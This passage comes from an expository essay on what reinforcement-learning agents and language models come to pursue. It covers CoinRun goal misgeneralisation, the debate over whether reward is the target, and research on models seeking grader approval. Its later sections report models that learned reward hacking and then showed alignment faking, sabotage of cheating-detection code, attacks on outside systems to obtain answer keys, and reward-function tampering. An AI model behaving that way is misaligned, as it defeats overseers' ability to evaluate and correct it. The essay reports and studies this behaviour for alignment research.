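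In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), Guowei Xu, Mert Yuksekgonul and James Zou identified a small set of neurons whose activity predicted success, and others that responded when the result was better or worse than predicted. They compared the first group with value signals in the brain and the second with dopamine signals. Disabling the neurons that predicted success damaged the model's reasoning, but this could have happened for other reasons. For example, those neurons might also carry other information that the model needs. A more specific test would be to raise or lower the signal partway through a solution and check whether the model persists with an approach it would otherwise have abandoned.

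*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) presents a training method that estimates value from the internal activity of the model being trained, so it doesn't need a second model of the same size. The estimate affects what the model learns because people have connected it to the training process. Without such a connection, a value signal inside a language model can guide what the model writes next, but it doesn't by itself change the model's weights.

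## What trained agents come to pursue

A designer chooses an agent's reward but does not specify what the agent will aim for, so people have to infer that from its behaviour. If a trained agent heads for something unexpected, it may be receiving reward there, its critic may be overestimating the value of being there, or its policy may have kept a tendency that worked during training. These causes can look identical until something in the environment changes.

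### One distant goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one example of a finished task, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin, but no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. The other two arm tasks were putting a lid on a box and putting a peg into a hole. In a fourth task, a moving point had to get through a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at any of the arm tasks.

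The agent's critic learned which states tend to follow which actions. It converted the current state and action into one list of numbers, φ(s, a), and a possible future state g into another, ψ(g). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gave its estimate:

C(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

Training raised the critic's score for states the agent reached after the action and lowered it for unrelated ones. A perfect critic would give log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g), where Q measures how likely the action is to lead to g and ρ(g) measures how common g is overall. Since ρ(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to the goal. Unlike an ordinary critic with a sparse reward, this one also learns from failed attempts, because it can train on whatever states the agent reached.

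The agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. Before succeeding, the arm learned to move its hand, then push the object, then pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as punching the lid over. When people supplied a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals, the same algorithm did worse on all four tasks. Soft actor-critic, a standard method, rarely reached the goals even with detailed rewards for progress. A method that generates its own subgoals had some success, but only in the maze.

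Nothing in the algorithm rewarded pushing the block. The critic most likely generalised, giving high values to states that resembled the goal before the agent had ever reached it. This fits with the finding that single-goal training stopped working well when the researchers replaced the two lists with one ordinary network, so how the critic represents states matters. It also fits with the arm exploring less once it could reach the goal reliably, since an agent rewarded for pushing would have had reason to continue. But Liu and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why the method works.

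### Subgoals inside a sequence model

A model can also learn subgoals from recordings of other agents. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained models to predict the next action of experts that visited coloured places in a set order. Some experts moved around a grid and others controlled a four-legged robot. The recordings included no rewards or destination labels. In the grid world, a simple classifier could still identify the expert's current destination from the model's internal activity, and the classifier's confidence increased as the expert moved.

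To find out whether this activity could control behaviour, the researchers altered it. For each destination they trained a matrix U and changed the activity e in a middle layer of the model:

e ← e + Ue

With one matrix switched on, the model headed for one colour. By switching matrices in the right order, the researchers could make it complete routes that were longer than any in its training data and had the colours in new orders.

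A second network, the metacontroller, then learned without labels to find such interventions and decide when to switch between them. Reinforcement learning on the metacontroller's choices reached a high success rate, although the only reward came at the end of a complete route. GRPO, which adjusted the original model's individual actions, failed. That model had about one chance in a million of completing a new route by sampling actions one at a time, so it almost never received a reward. CompILE, an earlier method for finding subroutines in recordings, also did not succeed within a million episodes.

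The model had learned a set of skills and a representation of where other agents were going. Neither was a reward or a value estimate, because the model did not favour red over blue until someone switched on a matrix or trained the metacontroller. The researchers had also designed every task as trips to coloured places, so the model recovered subgoals that were already in the tasks.

### The coin and the end of the level

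The best-known example of an unwanted aim comes from CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents to collect a coin worth a reward of 10, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end.

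In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The CoinRun agent did this, and so failed to collect its reward even though it had been given the right one. The bicycle agent's problem was different, because it collected plenty of reward but the reward itself was faulty.

Langosco and colleagues tested what raised the critic's value estimates, using 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then let agents pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agents ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

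The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to the wrong thing, and the policy's behavior didn't match what the critic valued. In PPO the critic helps train the policy, but the policy doesn't use it to choose actions. Running right is best described as a habit that the reward strengthened, and more training with the coin in other places could correct it.

In another game, agents received a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys they already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. These agents had never received a reward for picking up a key, unlike those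 trained with Zheng and colleagues' reward network.

Sometimes the training doesn't determine which behaviour is correct. A designer who trains agents to reach a yellow line might want them to pursue either yellow objects or lines. When agents trained this way had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time.

More varied training helps. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins throughout it. But a designer has to notice that the coin and the end of the level coincide before deciding to separate them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that automatically looks for such ambiguities, generates two possible rewards and has a person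 choose the right one.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead changes which levels the agent practises on. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But the agent may lose all the reward on the unusual level, so training that selects levels with high regret will keep returning to it. The paper proves that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst expected regret cannot misgeneralise in this way, whereas one that nearly maximises average reward can. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random sampling of levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. These methods also need some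 levels in which the two goals differ.

### Preferences left over from earlier training

Some of the unintended goals that agents learn are surprisingly orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from training.

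The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, and B scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Training did not require this consistency, but scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

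Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. Preferences learned from the first goal persisted after training on the second, even when the two goals shared no features. When the goals did share a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

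These preferences can outlast the reward that created them, but they probably aren't new rewards. In these experiments, the second stage of training contained only the new goal object, so the agent never reached the old one and found it unrewarding. Value estimates and habits can last a long time if the agent has no experience that would correct them. The same explanation might apply to a founder who still cares about a company that can never be sold.

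### Whether reward is the aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward is a signal that shapes an agent during training, and that the trained agent need not aim for reward or even represent it. On this view, agents like those in CoinRun are not necessarily trying to get reward and failing.

In a policy-gradient update, the return determines how strongly training reinforces an action, but it is usually not an input to the policy. If an agent sees a coin, moves towards it and receives a reward, training strengthens whatever computation led from seeing the coin to moving towards it. That computation can represent coins without representing reward.

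Turner also argued that an agent with other aims would have a reason not to seize control of its reward. For example, if an agent that cared about coins and understood its training started pressing a button that produced reward, training would make it care about the button, and it would collect fewer coins. He thought deep reinforcement learning was unlikely to produce an agent that valued reward by default, but he didn't rule it out.

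In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Quintin Pope said that although the language model GPT-4 was trained to reduce its errors in predicting text, he thought any goals it had were not about reducing those errors.

Turner's account of training is convincing, but it leaves open which computations training will strengthen. In CoinRun, running to the right was simple and always worked. A language model may train on thousands of different tasks, each graded by a program or another model. Working out what the grader rewards could be useful in nearly all of them, so the process Turner described could strengthen that computation.

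### Models that look for the grader

An honest model and one that seeks approval behave the same way as long as the grader rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while the other set swapped these preferences.

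Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
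|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke promises at a rate of about 87% before it saw the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break them. It stopped because it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

The researchers used 14 coding tests in which the documents described preferences about style, such as quotation marks. The models' tendency to side with the grader rose on average over the run, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. It is therefore unlikely that later versions had just absorbed the documents better, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

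These results are strong evidence against the view that reward is never part of a trained model's aims. They don't show that the models wanted higher reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader affect what it does, whether it treats approval as an end or as a means to something else. The tests are also only weak evidence about the released o3, which had further training.

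### A signal and a target

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, traces part of the dispute to the word "reward". Reward is supposed to be both a simple signal that updates an agent's estimates and what the agent tries to obtain, and standard theory uses one number for the two roles.

In people, no single thing seems to be both the signal that drives learning and the goal they pursue. If human reward is only the innate signal from things like food and sex, then science and love are just ways of producing more of that signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it. If reward is instead the achievement of learned goals, such as proving a theorem, it is hard to explain how people learned those goals, since learning already required a target.

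His solution is to treat reward as evidence of a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. The mind estimates this quantity much as vision estimates distance from light on the retina. Sweetness is evidence that a doughnut is good, and reading that it contains 600 calories is evidence against it. An agent that understood this wouldn't want to trigger the signal artificially, because that would only give it misleading evidence. He notes that ordinary temporal-difference learning still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average, but not if, for example, healthy eating is what matters and the signal responds to sugar.

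On this account, a founder who comes to care about the company has acquired a new estimate of basic value but still has the same target, so the account needs no new kind of reward. However, de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation, and it is hard to see what observation could show that a mind has no such quantity.

### Byrnes and the era of experience

Steven Byrnes is much less confident that learned values will turn out well. In *Reward Function Design*, he quotes his reply to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where Silver and Sutton propose rewarding agents with measured signals and user feedback. He objects that their plan leaves a technical problem unsolved, because the agent's values can fail by matching the reward too closely or too loosely.

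An agent whose values match the reward too closely will exploit mistakes in the reward. If users' feedback is part of the reward, for example, the agent could gain by forcing users to give good feedback. An agent whose values match the reward only loosely may pursue something else, as the CoinRun agents did. Byrnes's favourite example is a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned values count against taking it, even though it would produce reward. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, which amounts to editing their own reward function.

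This is admirable in a person but worrying in a machine whose designer relies on the reward to correct it. Once an agent has carried out a plan to change its reward function, that correction may never come. The argument applies most directly to agents that use learned values to choose between plans, as Byrnes thinks people do. The CoinRun agents did not use their critic to choose actions, so they are a weaker comparison than he suggests.

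### How cheating spreads

Models that learn to get reward by cheating can also start behaving badly in ways nobody rewarded. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used documents or prompts to tell a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated.

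After the model learned to cheat, researchers asked about its goals, and about half its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

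Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that cheating is acceptable, reduced the model's other misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The rewarded actions were much the same, so the other misbehaviour seems to have come largely from what the model associated with cheating. It had presumably learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things too.

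*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated the main result with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on a combined score from an automated audit and two staged scenarios, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. However, another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tested.

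Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find faults. The model then approved of cheating, even when challenged, but this approval was a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it. After it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

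### What behaviour can reveal

A larger experiment by some of the same Anthropic researchers produced a model that was harder to recognise. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader.

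The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving would not earn a high score. The researchers found no sign that it was protecting itself, sabotaging research or seeking reward beyond the current episode. The 2025 model did attempt sabotage, so learning to cheat evidently doesn't always produce the same aims. Qi, Wright and colleagues say it was very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong. Anthropic reported a similar problem after assessing real security incidents involving its models, where checks before release had not revealed misalignment that severe.

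More testing of the same kind may not help, because a model that seeks approval has an incentive to pass. In the study by Højmark and colleagues, some models recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user for that reason. Tampering also doesn't prove that an agent was seeking reward, since Metoyer's agents raised their reward with the reset action while behaving almost at random.

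Even a complete record of an agent's choices can fit more than one aim. Byrnes discusses a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. This is foolish if the customer cares about pizza, but it is a cheap way to get what they want if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen.

Behaviour reveals most about an agent's aims when an experimenter creates a situation in which two possible aims require different actions. Letting agents pass through the wall ruled out that they wanted to reach it, and changing a model's beliefs about its grader showed that its honesty depended on those beliefs. Each test separates only the aims that someone thought to compare. Neither test could show whether approval was an end in itself, since a model that wanted approval and one that wanted to avoid retraining would both try to please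 the grader. These two models might act differently if they believed that training had ended for good.
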